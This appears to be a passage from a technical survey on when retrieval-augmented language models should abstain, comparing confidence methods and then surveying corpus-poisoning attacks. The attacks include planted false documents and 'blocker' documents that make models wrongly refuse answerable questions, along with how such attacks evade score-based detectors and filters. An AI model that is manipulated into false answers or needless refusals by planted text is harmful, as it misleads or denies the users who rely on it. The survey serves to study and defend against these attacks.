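Goswami uses the links between retrieved facts. A language model extracts the facts from the text and splits the question into steps, and the system then selects a chain of facts that leads to an answer. For the country of Alice's birthplace, the chain might be "Alice was born in Paris" and "Paris is in France". The system also collects other facts that share an entity with the chain, and links facts i and j with a weight wᵢⱼ, which is their squared cosine similarity. If P is the set of selected facts, the boundary cut is

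E = Σ wᵢⱼ, over all i in P and j outside P

A low cut means the chain has few close neighbours. The system answers if E is at or below a threshold. On 400 multi-hop queries, the cut had an area under the accuracy-coverage curve of 0.785, compared with 0.736 for the best score-based method. The system correctly answered all 71 queries with a cut of zero, but only 67.6% of the 71 queries with the highest retrieval scores.

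The 71 queries contain only 65 different questions, so the true accuracy is above 94.5% with 95% confidence. Most of the benefit comes from these queries and from recognising incomplete chains. Among queries with a complete chain and at least one neighbour, the cut was no better than random abstention (0.600, against an overall accuracy of 0.630).

On single-step questions, the top-two margin again performed poorly. Its area was 0.823, below the 0.917 expected from random abstention. The boundary cut reached 0.975.

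A link doesn't show whether two facts agree. Both "Alice was born in Lyon" and a second copy of "Alice was born in Paris" would raise the cut, and the copy might raise it more because its wording is closer. The method also depends on the graph. On LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory, it reached 0.736 with links between neighbouring sessions, while the best alternative reached 0.887.

### The model's memory or the documents

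Passages can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, have the model answer once from memory and once with 20 retrieved passages, and then choose one of the two answers. Let ℓ(y | x) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. For the memory answer y_D, the retrieved answer y_R, the question q and the passages P, the method computes

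M_prior = ℓ(y_R | q) − ℓ(y_D | q)

M_bind = [ℓ(y_R | q, P) − ℓ(y_R | P)] − [ℓ(y_D | q, P) − ℓ(y_D | P)]

M = M_prior + 0.5 × M_bind

and uses the retrieved answer if M is above −1.5. The first term shows how plausible the retrieved answer is without the passages. The second shows how much more the question adds to its probability once the passages are there. Subtracting ℓ(y | P) removes the advantage of a name that is merely prominent in the text. These margins compare answers, so they are unrelated to s1 − s2.

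The table gives the average F1 on two sets of multi-step questions. The oracle always picks the better answer.

| Model | Memory | Retrieval | TrustMargin | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 50.2 |

TrustMargin closes 25–41% of the gap between the better single source and the oracle. Removing the first term lowers the largest model's score by 3.6 points, and removing the second lowers it by 2.2. The method never abstains, so it can't help when both answers are wrong.

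As with TARG, relying on the model's memory could be a problem for private documents. Suppose the model, from memory, scores 12 weeks of parental leave well above the handbook's 90 days, with M_prior = −2.5. If M_bind is 1.5, M is −1.75 and the system keeps the wrong answer of 12 weeks.

### Telling conflict from agreement, and the cost

Only two of the four methods are designed to distinguish passages that agree from passages that contradict each other.

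| Method | Two passages agree | Two passages conflict | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context with model confidence | Sufficient | Insufficient, if the rater sees both | One rater call, or about four with FLAMe for 6,000 tokens; open models also need 20 sampled answers and at least five checks |
| SURE-RAG | Both support the draft | One supports it, one refutes it | One run of a small model per claim and passage |
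| Boundary cut | Links raise the cut | Links raise the cut | No model calls if the graph exists |
| TrustMargin | No direct check | No direct check | A second answer and six probability calculations |

SURE-RAG runs a small encoder five times for five passages, which takes much less computation than five calls to a large language model. However, the system has to draft an answer before checking it, so abstaining doesn't save the computation used for generation. A sufficiency rater can run before the model writes anything. TrustMargin needs the probabilities of given answers, which many commercial APIs don't provide. The boundary cut is the check that takes the least computation, but building its graph required a language model to extract facts and split the questions.

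Reading the passages only when the scores look doubtful, as Veselý proposes, would save calls but could miss a page about the wrong year.

### Can the generator abstain by itself?

A model that reliably declined to answer when its passages were inadequate would need no separate check. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether open models do this on short factual questions. They first established which answers a model knew without retrieval, then added relevant or irrelevant passages.

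With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused 35.5% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The reported rates imply that it refused about 37% of the others, so its refusals hardly depended on whether it could answer without the passages. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it refused no questions, and 86.3% of its answers were right.

The researchers then used two methods to train the model to refuse. One used questions without passages, and the other added irrelevant passages. In the table, a good outcome is a right answer, or a refusal when the model couldn't answer the question from memory.

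| Model | All irrelevant: known answers refused | All irrelevant: good outcomes | One relevant: known answers refused | One relevant: good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| Trained without passages | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |

Training with irrelevant passages more than doubled the good outcomes when retrieval failed, but made the model worse at using a relevant passage. An operator whose searches usually succeed could therefore lose more than they gain. The scoring also counts a refusal as a mistake if the model knew the answer, but a company may want its assistant to decline whenever the documents don't support an answer.

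Joren and colleagues had less success with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They replaced the answers to 20% of its training questions with "I don't know", choosing questions with insufficient context. On MuSiQue, the model's abstention rate then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Agreement between sampled answers is another signal. Zhou and colleagues drew 16 answers per question and tested three measures of agreement. One was the share of samples with the most common answer minus the share with the second most common, a kind of top-two margin for answers. This margin gave the best-calibrated confidence of the three when no relevant passage was available, but the share of the most common answer alone was usually better when there was one.

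They also compared the model's uncertainty with and without passages, so that the system could answer from memory when irrelevant text had made it less certain. For the model trained with irrelevant passages, this raised the rate of good outcomes from 67.3% with a plain confidence threshold to 72.9%, and cut refusals of known answers from 46.2% to 17.6%. The test used only irrelevant passages. The method samples 16 answers with passages and 16 without, for a total of 32 generations per question.

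### Guessing without documents

Newer and larger models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with 6,000 questions in six broad domains. It gives the models no retrieved passages, so it is not a test of retrieval. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly:

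hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for the share of questions answered correctly, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't ensure that a model recognises which ones it lacks.

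A low rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. The rate also differs from selective risk. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it answers 23.6% of all questions wrongly, and its selective risk is 23.6 / 83.6, or 28%. With the same accuracy and a rate of 4%, its selective risk would be 2.6%.

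Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text can make a model abstain less, so an operator choosing a model for RAG can't assume that either figure will hold once passages are in the prompt. The operator should measure abstention with the actual retriever, prompt and documents, including questions that the collection can't answer.

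## Planted documents that look decisive

Reading the passages doesn't help much if someone wrote them to mislead the system. The scores don't protect against this either, because anyone who can add documents to the collection can influence both the top score and its distance from the rest. Suppose the two genuine handbook pages score 0.82 and 0.81, a margin of 0.01. Someone then adds a page that wrongly gives parental leave as 30 days and matches the question closely enough to score 0.93. The margin rises to 0.11, and the false page looks like a clear winner. A second false page at 0.93 would reduce the margin to zero, and the list would look like the harmless case of two pages that agree.

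An attacker may want to make a false answer look well supported, or to make the system refuse a question it could answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also surveys attacks that extract private data or bias answers about demographic groups, but those are less relevant to the choice between answering and abstaining.

### False answers with strong support

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five false texts per target question to a collection of about 2.7 million. On Natural Questions (NQ), the system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. At most 0.4% of 1,000 answers to other questions changed. CRAG's evaluator scores every passage for relevance before the model answers, but the false texts were relevant, and CRAG still gave the attacker's answer to 78% of the target questions.

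The false documents can be a tiny part of the collection. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval alone in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planting five documents per query in collections of a few thousand. A small bi-encoder ranked at least one planted document in the top ten for every query. With a hybrid of word matching and vector search, 54.7% of the attacked queries about scientific claims still had a relevant document in the top ten. A predictor of retrieval success could therefore correctly predict success for these queries even if the prompt also contained planted text.

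In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested whether unusual scores reveal an attack. Their system retrieved five passages per question. They used 500 clean queries to set a threshold on the score gap, so that the system would abstain on about 1% of clean queries. The table shows how many of the answers containing the attacker's claim this detector stopped.

| Dataset and model | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
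|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| NQ, Llama-3-8B | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| NQ, Mistral-7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

A single planted passage presumably scored so far above the genuine ones that the gap was abnormal. When planted passages filled most of the list, their scores were similar and the gap looked normal. A rule that answers when the margin is wide would do even worse with one planted passage, because the abnormal gap would trigger an answer.

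### Refusals on demand

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding one "blocker document" can stop a system from answering a chosen question. Blocker documents ranked first for 82% of their target queries on NQ and 50% on MS MARCO, and never appeared in the results for other target queries. Depending on the model and setup, the system stopped answering 28–73% of the queries it had answered before.

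These early documents were easy to detect because much of their text was gibberish. Perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability, averaged 291 for the blocker documents and 16 for clean ones. Rewording the query also reduced the refusal rate to 2–16%, although some clean queries went unanswered. Retrieving ten passages instead of five helped less, lowering the rate from 66% to 51% for one model and from 39% to 26% for another.

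Newer blocker documents are harder to filter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, used fluent text that makes a harmless question appear risky to answer. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with one planted document per query and a filter that screened new uploads for hidden instructions. On average, the models still refused 62.1% of the queries they had answered without the attack. For GPT-5.2 on NQ, the filter cut the refusal rate from 21.5% to 5.0% for older documents, but only from 76.3% to 73.1% for the new ones. Reranking didn't reliably help. Without the filter, one reranker left GPT-5.2's refusal rate almost unchanged at 77.8%, and another raised it to 89.8%.

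An attacker could also make a system that abstains on small margins withhold an answer without influencing the language model. A planted page that scores almost the same as the best genuine page brings the margin close to zero. Detectors like the one Dahal and Xiong tested create a similar problem. Each attack they stop ends in an abstention, so an attacker who wanted the question to go unanswered still succeeds.

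### CoRM-RAG and the biased question

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the question is misleading and the documents are unaltered. Someone who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" assumes that it does, and a search for similar text may return pages that repeat the mistake. The paper's method, CoRM-RAG, reranks the results with an "evidence critic", a small cross-encoder trained to recognise documents that lead to the right answer despite a misleading question.

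The training is counterfactual because it tests what the model would have answered if the user had asked the same question with a different bias:

1. Take about 10,000 NQ questions with known answers. A language model rewrites each one in five ways, adding a false premise, another mistaken belief or an irrelevant remark. One example is "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"
2. Search with the original question and with every rewritten version.
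3. Give a larger "teacher" model each document with each rewritten question. The document's robustness score, r, is the share of versions that the teacher answers correctly. If it gets four of the five right, r is 0.8.
4. Form groups of 11 documents, with one from the original search that has r above zero and ten from a biased search that have r = 0. Train the critic to rank the first document highest and to predict r for all 11.

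The loss for each group is the sum of two losses. The first is the common ranking loss, which compares the first document with the other ten. The second is the loss that Bacellar used to fit the RCS, with r in place of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it is meant to make the critic's score a probability. However, ten of the 11 training documents have r = 0 by design, and real result lists may have a different mix, so an operator should check on a calibration set whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability.

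In use, the critic scores the top 100 passages. The system abstains if the highest score is below a threshold, and otherwise forwards only the documents that reach the threshold. The decision to abstain depends on the highest score itself, not on its margin over the second-highest.

### Why one curve rises and the other stays flat

The biased test set, Biased-NQ, has 3,610 questions from the NQ test set. GPT-4o rewrote each to include one of the same three kinds of bias. The table shows the share of correct answers when the system had to answer every question, with Qwen3-8B writing the answers.

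| Reranker | Neutral NQ | Biased-NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-encoder | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Cross-encoder trained on biased questions | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.0% |
| Evidence critic | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The critic beats the standard cross-encoder by 11.7 points on biased questions, but also by 7.8 points on neutral ones, perhaps because it was trained on NQ. Only the 3.9-point difference between these gains reflects better resistance to bias.

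The critic's scores also help with abstention. Dropping the least confident 20% of queries raises accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, close to the 65.8% that a perfect confidence score would reach at that coverage. At 50% coverage, accuracy is 78.0%, so the selective risk is still 22%.

The standard cross-encoder's risk-coverage curve stays roughly flat, so abstaining on low scores works little better than abstaining at random. The score measures how well a passage matches the question, and when the question contains a mistake, a passage that repeats the mistake can match as well as one that corrects it. Liu and colleagues attribute the flat curve to bias in the questions, but they plot no curve for neutral questions. Bias may not be the only cause, since Holdcroft and colleagues found that the retriever's top score barely predicted right answers even when the questions were unbiased.

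All three manipulations in Biased-NQ change the question. The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the critic scored 47.0% and the standard cross-encoder scored 35.5%. They didn't test planted documents, documents that provoke refusals, or an attacker who knows how the critic works.

The critic may not resist planted documents. When the researchers left false premises out of the training, accuracy on questions containing them fell from 50.2% to 45.4%, so protection against one kind of bias did not fully carry over to another. They also suggest that the critic responds to qualities such as clarity and density of facts, which a planted document could have. Unlike the teacher, which could compare its answers with known correct ones during training, the critic has only the text to go on.

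### Provenance and independent agreement

Checking where documents come from is the most direct defense, because these attacks require a way to add text. An operator can restrict who may edit the handbook, record the author and date of every page, and keep customer reviews or web pages out of answers about company policy. These rules don't stop an insider or someone with a stolen account, and none of the experiments described here tests them.

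Indirect evidence suggests that trusted sources help. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared 432 RAG configurations and found that adding a clean database could reduce the influence of planted text, while copying that text into both databases increased it. A second database therefore helps little if it automatically imports everything from the first.

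Agreement between passages is useful only if the passages are independent. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes an attack that spreads support for a false claim across several plausible documents. The attack worked through the combined effect of weak signals, and checking documents one at a time was less likely to expose it. The methods from the previous section could make matters worse, because five planted pages supporting the same false answer would count as sufficient context, and SURE-RAG would probably find strong support and no conflict. An operator should count pages by the same author as one source.

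*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits the influence of any one passage by dividing the passages into groups, having the model answer from each group separately and combining the answers. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version. With one planted passage, it reduced the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 64 to 42 out of 100 on NQ, but the number stayed at 60 on HotpotQA. With five planted passages, a language model judged that the system's answers endorsed the false claim in 57% of cases on NQ and 71% on HotpotQA.

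### Deduplication and text filters

Removing exact duplicates left the attack's success rate on NQ at 97% in Zou and colleagues' test, because the false texts differed in wording. Reranking for diversity also failed to keep planted documents out of the top ten in Sung and colleagues' experiment.

Looser similarity checks are more promising because, as *GRADA* (2025) points out, planted documents often resemble one another. But the handbook and the staff FAQ also resemble each other, so a filter that removes every group of similar documents could remove the right answer. A single planted document may not stand out. *ADMIT* (2025) mixed one with nine clean passages and found no clear difference in word overlap, and detecting it by perplexity worked worse than guessing.

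TrustRAG clusters the passages and has the language model compare them with its own knowledge. With one planted passage, it reduced endorsements of the false claim from 35 to 11 out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on NQ. Its effect on clean questions is unclear, because the judge couldn't decide whether the answer was right for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 80 without the defence. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements to 61 on HotpotQA and 55 on NQ.

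### Monitoring abstentions

A rising abstention rate could reveal a broad attack, but a targeted one may barely change it. Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries a month and abstains on 1,500. If a planted document blocks a question asked 20 times a month, the rate rises from 15.0% to 15.2%. As Shafran and colleagues note, individual refusals don't look suspicious either, because language models often refuse for lack of information or for safety reasons.

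A more informative check would be to run a list of important questions with known answers after every index update. If the system now refuses one of them or answers it differently, the operator can repeat the question without the newly added documents. Dahal and Xiong's experiments support this second step. With five planted passages on NQ, the system began giving the attacker's claim on 90 questions, and removing the passages eliminated it on 87 of them. The researchers knew which passages to remove, but an operator would have to narrow them down by date or author. The list also can't reveal attacks on other questions.

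### Why clean calibration gives no guarantee

The guarantees for thresholds rely on the assumption that new queries and their results resemble the calibration data. Ordinary changes in documents or users can break this assumption, but an attacker can break it deliberately and keep adjusting the attack until it works.

Suppose a threshold limits the error rate to 5% on clean data, and an attacker then targets 1% of the answered queries and makes all of those answers wrong. The overall error rate rises only to 0.99 × 5% + 1%, or about 6%, but everyone who asks a targeted question gets a false answer.

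Raising the threshold can make this worse. If genuine pages score at most 0.88 and planted ones score 0.93, a threshold of 0.90 rejects every genuine answer and accepts every planted one, so the selective risk is 100%. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes rejecting texts with unusually high similarity to the question, but *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that relevant clean documents can be hard to distinguish from planted ones by their vectors alone.

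Calibrating on known attacks helps only if future attacks resemble them. With RobustRAG, by contrast, Xiang and colleagues can prove a minimum answer quality for some queries, even against an attacker who knows the defence, as long as the number of malicious passages stays within a fixed limit. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the planted passages score, but it doesn't hold when they fill the whole retrieved list.
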